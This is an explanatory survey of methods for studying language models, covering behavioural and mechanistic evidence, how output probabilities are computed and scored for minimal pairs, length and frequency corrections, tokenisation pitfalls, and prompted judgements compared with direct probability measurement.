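# Studying language models through their output probabilities and explaining their individual predictions

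## What a model does in general and why it gave one particular output

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Some researchers study what a model does in general, such as whether it reliably matches verbs to their subjects, usually by running many inputs and measuring the outputs. Others study why it gave one particular output for a particular input, often by looking at the calculation inside the model.

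### From text to an output distribution

Virtually all modern language models use the Transformer architecture, as Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language*. A separate program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) give the example of "This is preposterous!", which a tokeniser might cut into six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". They put the usual vocabulary at 30,000 to 250,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers set during training, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually between ten and a hundred.

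Each layer has two main steps. The attention step moves information between positions in the text. For every token, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and computes the weighted sum of the values. In "the girl who had three dogs plays", attention lets information about "girl" reach the position just before the verb. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results of both steps to its input vectors and passes the sums to the next layer. Every number the model computes along the way is called an activation.

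After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, which yields a raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

*In cautious defense of LLM-ology* (Trott, 2023) uses the prompt "I like my coffee with cream and", after which a model might rate "sugar" above "salt" and "salt" above "soap". Suppose those three tokens were the whole vocabulary, with invented logits of 5, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 156.8. Dividing each by their sum gives the output distribution, with probabilities of 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. This distribution depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing. The gap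 of 3 between "sugar" and "salt" fixes their odds at $e^3$, or about 20 to 1.

So far the model has produced no text. Something still has to pick a token from the distribution, and Chang and Bergen list the common ways of doing so:

- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "sugar".
- Temperature sampling draws at random after dividing the logits by a number $\tau$. With $\tau = 1$ the draw follows the distribution as it stands, and with $\tau = 2$ the probability of "salt" rises from 0.047 to 0.171.
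- Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Nucleus sampling draws only from the top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, "sugar" alone would qualify.

The chosen token joins the end of the text and the whole calculation runs again.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes a language model, which returns the distribution, from a language model system, which adds at least a rule for picking tokens and may add tools or further models. The distinction matters when explaining why a chatbot wrote something odd. Suppose the coffee prompt yields "salt". The model gave "salt" a probability of 0.047, and a random draw then selected it. Studying the model's internals can explain the probability but not the draw. Mechanistic explanation, as Ayonrinde and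 Jaburi define it, accounts for why the output distribution is as it is.

The model is a deterministic function, so the same input should always give the same distribution. Online services are less consistent. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, point out that commercial models had changed from day to day and given unstable results even on queries that are deterministic in theory.

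### Studying outputs and studying internals

Chang and Bergen survey more than 250 behavioural studies, which they define as studies that treat the model as a black box, using only the input text and the model's probability distribution over possible output text. Researchers write controlled inputs, often based on psycholinguistics experiments, and draw inferences from the responses. Researchers who work at the mechanistic level instead examine internal representations, single neurons and attention heads, which are the separate attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel.

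Chang and Bergen exclude from their survey models that were fine-tuned, or trained further, for a specific task such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. They do so because fine-tuning on a narrow dataset tends to teach a model accidental correlations between the texts and their labels, and can erase grammatical and semantic information that the model had learned before. Testing the tuned model may therefore reveal little about language models in general. The survey's results come mostly from English-language models from 2023 or earlier, without the general-purpose tuning on instructions and human preferences that commercial chatbots have usually gone through. The definition of a behavioural study does not depend on these limits, but someone would have to check the particular results again on a current chatbot.

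Several writers explain the contrast through David Marr's levels of analysis, from cognitive science. Marr distinguished what a system computes and why (the computational level), the procedure and representations it uses (the algorithmic level), and its physical realisation (the implementation level). The contrast fits these levels only loosely. Chang and Bergen place mechanistic work at the algorithmic level, while *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), which defends experiments with prompts as a scientific method, places it at the implementation level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree with Chang and Bergen because, they argue, the implementation of a neural network is matrix multiplication, and there is essentially nothing left to find out about that. Since people who agree about the methods disagree about the level, sorting studies by the evidence they use is safer.

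*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates evidence from a model's internals into a representational level, which concerns what information the activations encode, and a mechanistic level, which concerns whether the model causally uses that information. For example, an activation might reliably indicate whether the subject of a sentence is plural even though the later layers don't use it. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a full mechanistic explanation identifies the component parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon.

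### Evidence and scope are separate choices

The terms "behavioural" and "mechanistic" describe a study's evidence and don't specify how widely its claims apply. Evidence and scope are easy to confuse because the best-known behavioural studies make claims about thousands of inputs, while a question about mechanism often begins with a single strange output. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) puts scope (the whole model or a single output) and access (internal architecture or black box) on separate axes. Researchers work in all four of the resulting combinations.

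Minimal-pair studies describe a model's outputs for a class of inputs. Researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to two texts that differ only in the property under study, such as "the boy eats" and "the boy eat", and repeat this over a large set of pairs. Chang and Bergen report that language models consistently assign the higher probability to the grammatical token, but perform worse when the construction is complex or the words are rare. This claim is about English sentences of a certain type, so a single pair could not support it.

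To find out which words in the coffee prompt mattered, a researcher can delete them one at a time and measure the output distribution again, without looking inside the model. If the probability of "sugar" fell from 0.95 to 0.40 without "coffee" but stayed at 0.94 without "my", then "coffee" made a large difference on this prompt. This is a token-level attribution method, the type that *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) gives as its example of a local explanation, which explains an individual prediction. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines a local method as one that takes an input $x$ and the model's output $f(x)$ and constructs a simpler, interpretable function $g$ that accounts for that pair. Deleting "coffee" also leaves the ungrammatical "I like my with cream and", so part of the drop may come from the broken sentence rather than the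 missing word.

A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a model that researchers claim carries out a task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the circuit for indirect object identification, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, among the early examples in language models. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that has occurred only once. The circuit is supposed to account for all sentences of that form, whatever the names are.

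An attribution graph traces the estimated influence of a model's internal features on each other and on its output for a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use this method, and Barez and colleagues cite them for discovering circuits in large models.

The last combination shows why the two choices need separate names. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a 2024 review of interpretability research, classified mechanistic interpretability as global explanation, which describes a mechanism for an entire data distribution. An attribution graph is mechanistic but local, so it does not fit a scheme with a single axis. The review also acknowledges that many local explanations generalise into global ones and that local evidence can accumulate, though accumulating it requires repeating the analysis on other inputs.

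A claim about a circuit inside a model needs a stated population of inputs just as much as a claim about the model's grammar does. Trott observes that anyone with the weights (the numbers set in training) can work out exactly how a model will respond to the coffee prompt, down to the activation of every neuron, and still be unable to say how it responds to a class of prompts. Trott has the same complaint about screenshots of chatbot conversations, which people often offer as proof that a model has or lacks some ability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include this requirement in their definition, under which a mechanistic explanation is faithful to a model *over some data distribution*.

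Papers often mix these combinations. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of research on syntax in language models, annotated 140 mechanistic papers and found that the two most frequent approaches were probing, which tests what information activations contain, and behavioural methods. The use of behavioural methods is unsurprising, since a mechanistic explanation has to explain something the model does.

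### Behaviours as things that need explaining

Holtzman and colleagues develop that last remark into an argument about the order of research. They treat a generative model as a function $\mathcal{M}: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{R} \to \mathcal{Y}$, which maps an input and a source of randomness to an output. In a language model the randomness comes from sampling, so $\mathcal{M}$ corresponds to what Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call a system. A behaviour is a function $\mathcal{B}: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{F}$ from the same inputs to a set of features. One of their examples takes a prompt and predicts whether the model's text will end up in a repetition loop.

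A behaviour is informative to the extent that knowing $\mathcal{B}(X)$ reduces uncertainty about what the model will produce. Holtzman and colleagues measure this by mutual information,

$$I_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{M}(X,R);\mathcal{B}(X)) = H_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{M}(X,R)) - H_{\mathcal{D}}(\mathcal{M}(X,R)\mid\mathcal{B}(X)),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs and random draws. Take a toy model with only two possible outputs, equally common over the inputs of interest. Its entropy is 1 bit. A rule that always predicts the output supplies the whole bit. A rule whose two predictions are each right 90% of the time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty and supplies 0.53. The subscript $\mathcal{D}$ matters, because a rule that is informative about newspaper articles may be useless on computer code. Holtzman and colleagues also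 consider a uniform distribution over all possible inputs, most of which are gibberish, and few rules in terms of human language would survive that test.

Holtzman and colleagues want rules that are short as well as high in mutual information. Without the length requirement, if a model always takes the most probable token, the most informative "behaviour" is a copy of the model, which explains nothing. They propose minimising the length of the rule's description plus a weighted measure of the uncertainty that remains after the rule makes its prediction.

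To show why such rules should come early, they imagine a "Newformer", a model with an unfamiliar architecture that beats every Transformer on most benchmarks (standard tests of performance). Tools for inspecting attention would be useless on it, since it has no attention. Benchmark scores would show that it is better but not how. A list of known behaviours would give researchers somewhere to begin, such as checking whether it also copies names from its input or repeats phrases too often. Their historical example is copying. In 2019 Al-Rfou and colleagues observed that Transformer language models copy material from earlier in the text. Later researchers found attention heads that do the copying, and then induction heads, which continue more abstract patterns and appear to be responsible for much of a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. For contrast, they cite work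 on word vectors, where researchers noticed that the vectors spread unevenly across directions, considered this a defect and tried to fix it. Later results suggested that the unevenness may be harmless or even helpful.

The copying example supports studying behaviour first, but it also includes a discovery that went from mechanism to behaviour. After researchers found induction heads, they discovered pattern-matching behaviours that nobody had listed beforehand. Studying behaviour first is a good rule for choosing what to explain, but it is too strict as a rule for all discovery.

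Holtzman and colleagues call a behaviour an explanation of limited aspects of a model because it predicts them, but the philosopher Robert Cummins had argued that this kind of prediction does not explain. In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, a chapter on psychology from 2000, he holds that most laws in psychology are *effects*, well-confirmed regularities that need explaining. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who watch a speaking mouth hear a consonant like the one the mouth appears to make. If someone asks why a listener heard that consonant, "because of the McGurk effect" only names the observation. Cummins adds that prediction and explanation can each occur without the other. Sailors predicted tides from tables for centuries before Newton explained them, and his explanation did not improve the tables. The path of a falling leaf is well understood but hopeless to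 predict.

On this view, a minimal-pair study that finds correct agreement in 95% of sentences has established an effect. Saying that a model wrote "plays" after "the girl who had three dogs" because it follows subject–verb agreement identifies that output as an instance of the effect, but doesn't explain how the model matched the verb to the singular "girl" despite the plural "dogs" in between.

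Cummins allows that behaviour can provide evidence about mechanism. He compares two machines that multiply correctly. One uses the method of partial products taught in school, and the other adds a number to itself repeatedly. The adding machine takes twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N, but the schoolbook machine does not. Incidental effects like this difference in timing can rule out an account of how a system works even when the system's answers cannot. They can also mislead, because an engineer could build a third machine that calculates how long an adding machine would take and delays its answers to match.

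Researchers can explain some things about an output without looking inside the model. The deletion test on the coffee prompt is an experiment, and if it is sound, it identifies the presence of the word "coffee" as a cause of the output. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* argues more generally that changing prompts and changing internal components are both forms of intervention. Changing a prompt can show that a word made a difference, but researchers need to examine the model's internals to find the steps by which it did so.

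### Matching the question to the study

The useful combination depends on who is asking. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* observes that end users, physicians, and developers investigating an unusual failure need explanations of individual decisions, while scientists and business managers generally want to understand the model's broader patterns of behavior.

| Practical question | Evidence | Scope | Suitable study |
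|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model get subject–verb agreement right? | Outputs | A class of inputs | Minimal pairs drawn from a stated population of sentences |
| Does a new model keep a behaviour of the old one? | Outputs | A class of inputs | The same inputs run on both models |
| Which words in this prompt led to this answer? | Outputs | One input | Deleting or replacing words and measuring the distribution again |
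| Why did the same prompt give two different answers? | Outputs and sampling settings | One input | Comparing the two output distributions, then checking how the system picks tokens |
| Which parts of the model carry out this task? | Internals | A class of inputs | Finding a circuit and intervening on its parts |
| By what steps did this prompt lead to this answer? | Internals | One input | An attribution graph, with interventions to check it |

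## Measuring the probabilities a model assigns

Minimal-pair studies and word-deletion tests both rely on the probabilities a model assigns. The probability of a single next token is one entry in the model's output distribution. Most studies compare longer texts, so researchers must also choose how to combine many probabilities into one score, and that choice can change which text scores higher.

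### Scoring a text token by token

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, illustrate the method with the beginning "The keys to the cabinet". If a model matches verbs to their subjects, it should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. To find out, a researcher would:

1. get access to the model's log-probabilities, either by running an open model or through a service that returns them;
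2. split each text into tokens with the model's own tokeniser;
3. run the model and record the log-probability of each token given the tokens to its left;
4. add up the log-probabilities for each text;
5. subtract one total from the other.

Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" a probability of 0.10. Their natural logarithms are −1.20 and −2.30, so the log ratio is 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Since $e^{1.10}$ is about 3, "are" is three times as probable as "is". The remaining 0.60 goes to other tokens and does not affect the comparison. At a temperature of 1, the log ratio also equals the difference between the two verbs' logits.

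For a whole text $s$ with tokens $t_1, t_2, \ldots$, *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) gives the probability as

$$P(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{|s|} P(t_i \mid t_{<i}),$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. No sampling is involved, since the researcher already has the text and only needs the probability of each token in it.

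If the verb is the last word, everything before it is the same in both versions and cancels out of the ratio. If both sentences continue with "on the table", the probabilities of the added words can differ, because one version now has an agreement error before them. For example, if the model gives "on" a probability of 0.15 after "are" and 0.10 after "is", and gives the remaining words the same probabilities in both versions, the ratio rises from 3 (1.10 nats) for the verbs to 4.5 (1.50 nats) for the whole sentences. Researchers therefore have to specify which comparison they are reporting.

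Sometimes the error appears only after the word that differs between two sentences. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The key to the cabinet are" differ in the noun, but the second becomes ungrammatical only at the verb. At the noun, the model's probabilities only measure how likely "keys" and "key" are after "The", so the researcher has to compare the probability of "are" in the two contexts.

### Which services return log-probabilities

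Anyone who runs a model from its published weights can read every logit. The major commercial services are more restrictive, and in late 2026 their strongest models often return no logits or probabilities.

OpenAI's API reference, *Create a model response*, includes an option to return log-probabilities with the model's messages. For each position, the option returns the chosen token and up to 20 of the most probable alternatives. However, *Using GPT-6*, an OpenAI guide for developers, says to remove the log-probability settings unless "reasoning effort" is set to "none", which turns off the model's reasoning before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and the company's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, don't.

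Anthropic offers a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's service run on its Claude models. *OpenAI SDK compatibility* warns that the layer silently ignores most unsupported fields, and a 2025 version of the page lists the log-probability field among those ignored. A script that requests log-probabilities could therefore run without an error and receive none.

Google introduced log-probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (*Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A user of Google's developer forum has since reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returns them but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash do not (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Another post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API*, reports that they are also missing from one of Google's newer interfaces. These reports come from users, not Google, so it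 would be wise to send a test request before planning a study around a particular Gemini model.

A service that returns log-probabilities may still not return the ones a minimal-pair study needs. OpenAI returns them for text that the model writes, but to score "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", a researcher needs the probability of a sentence that the model did not write. Hu and Levy report that OpenAI stopped providing log-probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Researchers now mostly use open models to score sentences.

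### Adjusting for length and word frequency

Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer texts tend to score lower. Minimal pairs usually avoid the problem because both texts have the same number of tokens. For texts of different lengths, *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* tests two adjusted scores alongside the plain log-probability:

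$$\text{MeanLP}(s) = \frac{\log P(s)}{|s|}, \qquad \text{PenLP}(s) = \frac{\log P(s)}{\left(\frac{5+|s|}{5+1}\right)^{\alpha}}.$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ is a constant the researcher picks. For example, a five-token sentence with a log-probability of −20 scores higher on plain log-probability than a ten-token sentence with −30. MeanLP gives them −4 and −3, so the longer one scores higher. PenLP with $\alpha = 0.8$ gives about −13.3 and −14.4, so the shorter one scores higher again.

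Averaging can also inflate the scores of rare words. Tokenisers tend to split these words into pieces, and the later pieces may be almost certain given the first. If a rare name has three tokens with log-probabilities of −8, −0.1 and −0.1, its total is −8.2 and its mean is −2.7. A common name with a single token at −5 has a higher total but a lower mean, so averaging ranks the rare name first.

Common words also raise a sentence's probability whether or not the sentence is well formed. The usual correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) defines as

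$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|}.$$

$P_m(S)$ is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, and $P_u(S)$ is its unigram probability, the product of its words' overall frequencies, regardless of their order. Suppose "The cat slept" has a model log-probability of −12 and a unigram log-probability of −18, while "The lynx slept" has −17 and −23. The model log-probabilities differ by 5 nats, but subtracting the unigram log-probability and dividing by the three words gives both sentences a SLOR of 2. The difference comes entirely from "lynx" being a rarer word than "cat".

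*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* describes a 2017 test of such scores by Lau and colleagues, who asked crowd workers to rate the naturalness of sentences in several languages. They had damaged some of the sentences by machine-translating them into another language and back. SLOR was the most robust of the scores they tried. PenLP, which corrects only for length, later did better for some other models, so no single correction is best. Psycholinguists also use SLOR as a control variable. For example, *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) uses it to account for context, word frequency and length.

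SLOR's correction for word frequency can reverse a result. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinet" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.12 and "are" 0.10, so the correct verb leads by 0.18 nats. If "is" is twice as common as "are" in the language, SLOR subtracts 0.69 nats from that lead before dividing by length, which puts "are" ahead by 0.51 nats. On pairs this close, someone who tries several scores and reports the most flattering one can get almost any answer, so it is better to choose the score in advance. Researchers can also account for frequency when choosing the words. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) generates the same grammatical contrasts with words from several frequency ranges.

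Even with these adjustments, probability does not measure grammaticality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) scored grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences without pairing them. MeanLP and SLOR separated the two groups better than the other scores, but they ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. On standard minimal pairs, the same models assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time.

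### When several strings share a probability

Researchers usually want the probability of a word or an answer, but the model assigns probabilities to tokens. Many tokenisers attach the space between two words to the beginning of the second word. The token " cab" (with its space) could then be the whole word "cab" or the start of "cabinet", and its probability covers both.

Suppose a model gives the token " cab" a probability of 0.05 and then gives "inet" 0.90. Multiplying these yields 0.045 for "cabinet". If the researcher also records 0.05 for the word "cab", the two words total 0.095, although the model gave only 0.05 to everything that starts with " cab". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities calculated this way can add up to more than 1. It proposes counting the space after a word, instead of the one before it,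 as part of the word. The probability of "cab" then includes the probability that the word ends there, so it is at most 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005.

Sometimes more than one sequence of tokens can spell the same word. For example, " cabinet" might be a single token as well as " cab" plus "inet". In such cases, *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all the sequences to get the probability of the word. Another error is to leave a space at the end of the prompt. The token for a word such as "are" normally includes the space before it, so the model would have to continue from text that is split into tokens in an unusual way.

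Answers to questions have a similar problem, because people can word the same answer in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". Suppose a multiple-choice question lists "computer" and "radio", and the model assigns a probability of 0.15 to "computer", 0.18 to "radio" and 0.20 to "PC", which isn't listed. The two words for a computer have a combined probability of 0.35, but comparing only the listed answers selects "radio".

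Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability it would have in that kind of task without the particular question. If "computer" and "radio" get 0.01 and 0.03 after a generic "The answer is", the ratios are 15 and 6, and "computer" wins. But the correction does not add the 0.20 from "PC" to the probability of "computer". If both baselines were 0.03, the ratios would be 5 and 6, and "radio" would win, as it did before the correction.

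*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) defines the size of the competition as the total probability of the options' synonyms. Here it is 0.20, if "radio" has no synonyms. Listing every synonym is impractical, but the paper shows that competition cannot have changed the winner if the probability on all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. This condition holds for options at 0.60 and 0.25, where the unlisted strings have 0.15 and the gap is 0.35. In the computer example, the unlisted strings have 0.67 and the gap is 0.03, so competition could have changed the winner. The paper also found that getting a model to put more of its probability on the listed options does not always make its choices more accurate, so competition between wordings is only one of the reasons a model picks the wrong option.

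### Asking the model for a judgement instead

A simpler method is to ask the model which sentence is better. In 2023, Hu and Levy tested whether this gives the same result as measuring probabilities. They call such a question a metalinguistic prompt because it requires a judgement about language. The models they tested are long out of date, but the design of their comparison is still useful.

They used three sizes of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. There were four tasks:

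| Task | Materials | Direct measurement | Prompted judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Log-probability of the actual last word | Asks what word comes next |
| Choose between two words | 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Compares the two words' probabilities | Asks which word is more likely |
| Judge one sentence | 735 pairs such as "Every child has/have studied" | Compares the two sentences' probabilities | Asks of each sentence whether it is good English |
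| Choose between two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Same as above | Shows both sentences and asks which is better |

Each task had three kinds of prompt: a short question with the sentence right next to the point of measurement, an instruction beginning "You are a helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that put more words between the sentence and the answer. Hu and Levy compared the probabilities of the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No", rather than reading the models' written replies, so random sampling did not contribute to the differences.

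Direct measurement nearly always did best. The exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted last words better when given the instruction. Direct and prompted scores agreed less as the task became less like predicting a word, and as the prompt became less like the bare sentence. When Hu and Levy showed the models both sentences at once, every model that had done better than chance improved.

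That improvement affects how to interpret the single-sentence task, where the direct method only had to rank the two members of a pair, while the prompted method had to get "Yes" or "No" right for each sentence separately. A model that tends to answer "Yes" would fail the prompted test even if it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the grammatical sentence. The two-sentence task is the fairer comparison, and direct measurement generally did better there too. It did worse in a small trial in Mandarin Chinese, where a GPT-3.5 model scored about 0.6 with direct measurement and 0.8 with prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may have benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

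Hu and Levy conclude that failing a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical generalisation. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, because extra time or resources might help a person recover from an error but would not help a model. Hu and Levy answer that the probabilities a model assigns to the sentences themselves are a better candidate for its competence, and that answering a question about those sentences is an additional task, which the model can fail. Their data fit this view, at least for models that had trouble with the questions.

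Larger models have much less trouble with them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) repeated the comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. The direct score for a pair of sentences is $\log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$. The prompted score is the log-probability of the answer that picks $S_1$ minus that of the answer that picks $S_2$, averaged over both orders of presentation to remove a preference for whichever option comes first. If a model favours $S_1$ by 2 nats when $S_1$ is listed first but favours $S_2$ by 1 nat when $S_1$ is listed second, the average is 0.5 nats in favour of $S_1$.

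On 1,048 grammatical pairs, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate by direct measurement, and models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when prompted. So the advantage Hu and Levy found for direct measurement does not hold for large models. The results did support their other finding, that the two methods measure different things. Cohen's kappa between the methods was only about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be this low even when both methods are accurate. If each were right on 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they agreed on about 86.5%. They would mostly be making their mistakes on different pairs.

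Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers reveal anything special about its own probabilities. Model A's answers may match A's probabilities better than B's simply because A and B learned different things, so they included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. A's answers predicted the probabilities of these models about as well as they predicted A's own. The correlations were low, never exceeding 0.25, though Song and colleagues had left out the pairs on which nearly all models agreed. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in Wikipedia text, news, nonsense sentences and random sequences of words, also found no evidence that models have special access to their own probabilities. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result and that larger or closed models might behave differently.

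Whether a researcher should prompt a model or measure its probabilities depends on the claim being tested. Prompting is a reasonable way to find out whether a large model can judge grammar correctly, but testing a claim about the probabilities it assigns to sentences requires measuring them.

### Chat templates and first tokens

Developers tune chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which marks where each turn begins and ends. A sentence inside this template has a different left context from the same sentence on its own, so its probability may change. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) shows that a model's preference between the sentences in a minimal pair can change when the same text is placed before both and gradually lengthened. The paper did not test chat templates, but a template is also text before the sentence.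 A study of a tuned model should therefore state whether it used the template, and ideally report results with and without it.

A popular shortcut for multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply, but tuned models often begin with something else. Suppose a model gives "My" a probability of 0.90, "A" 0.04 and "C" 0.01, and then writes "My answer is C". The first-token method would record the answer as A. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the written answers of tuned models and found that the probabilities heavily misrepresented the answers. The probabilities were also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. The mismatch is worst on sensitive topics, where the model may refuse to answer.

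*Look at the Text* (2024) altered the questions in various ways and found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers. In Mistral, the one model whose first tokens matched its text, both were about equally stable. Song and colleagues tried to avoid the mismatch by adding "My answer is" to the end of the prompt, which makes an answer label a natural continuation, and measuring the next token. But the added words change the input, and they prevent refusals that the model would otherwise have given.

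*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows that a model's near-certainty about how to open a reply can have little to do with whether its solution will be right. The experiment forced Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, to begin its solutions to school mathematics problems with different tokens and then let it finish. The instruction-tuned version gave its top-ranked first token an average probability of 0.995 and the twentieth-ranked one about 0.0000003, but it solved almost the same number of problems with either. In the version without instruction tuning, the probabilities were more spread out, and accuracy fell from 70% with the top token to 55% with the twentieth.

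### Estimating the probability of an answer by sampling

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the steps differ from one run to the next. Suppose a researcher reads the log-probability of the final answer at the end of one run and finds a probability of 0.99. That is the probability of the answer given those particular steps, which may have all but settled it already. The probability of answer $a$ given only the prompt $x$ is an average over every possible course of reasoning $r$:

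$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

There are far too many possible courses of reasoning to add up, so the researcher has to sample. If 70 of 100 independent runs end in a given answer, the estimate is 0.70. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.046,$$

which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.79. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. This error covers only the random draws on one prompt; which prompts the researcher chose is a separate source of uncertainty. With an open model, one can get a more precise estimate from the same number of runs by averaging the answer's probability at the end of each run instead of counting answers.

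Sampling is also the way to study models that return no log-probabilities, such as GPT-6 Astra. Because researchers read whole answers, they can count "computer" and "PC" as the same answer and can still classify an answer that opens in an unusual way. The estimate describes the system as the company serves it, including how it picks tokens. OpenAI requires developers to remove the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so they cannot set the temperature to 1 to recover the model's own distribution.

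Repeated sampling is poor at detecting small probabilities. An answer with a probability of 0.001 would be absent from about 90% of batches of 100 runs, whereas its log-probability would easily distinguish it from an answer with a probability of 0.00001. To study rare outputs, researchers therefore need either thousands of runs or a model whose probabilities they can read.

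## Choosing inputs so that a difference in probability can be interpreted

Even an exact log-probability can be hard to interpret, because a text's length, the frequency of its words and how often people have reason to say what it means all affect it. "He went to the store" should be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store", although both are grammatical, because few sentences are about anyone called Cordelia. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), adds "herself" to both sentences to show how these influences can conflict with grammaticality. Only "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, but "He went to the store herself" has the more common beginning, so a model may give it the higher probability even if the model is sensitive to the error.

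A minimal pair holds the other causes constant. "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" differ only in the verb, so agreement should account for most of the difference in probability. But "is" may also be a more common word than "are". Researchers can remove that difference by testing both verbs after both subjects and computing

$$\Delta = \log\frac{P(\text{is}\mid\text{The key…})}{P(\text{are}\mid\text{The key…})} - \log\frac{P(\text{is}\mid\text{The keys…})}{P(\text{are}\mid\text{The keys…})}.$$

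Suppose a model gives "is" 0.12 and "are" 0.10 after the singular subject, but 0.10 and 0.30 after the plural one. The two log ratios are 0.18 and −1.10, so $\Delta$ is 1.28 nats. Subtracting the log ratios cancels any constant preference for one verb. A model that made "is" twice as probable as "are" after both subjects would get every singular sentence right, but its $\Delta$ would be zero.

### From subject–verb agreement to BLiMP

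Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested English subject–verb agreement in LSTMs, a type of neural network that was common before the Transformer. In most sentences the noun nearest the verb has the same number as the subject, so a network could usually choose the right verb form from that noun alone. They therefore concentrated on sentences with "attractors", nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. With four attractors, one of their networks chose the wrong verb form only 17% of the time. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) summarises the results as showing that the networks did well when their training targeted agreement, but that training them only to predict the next word was not enough.

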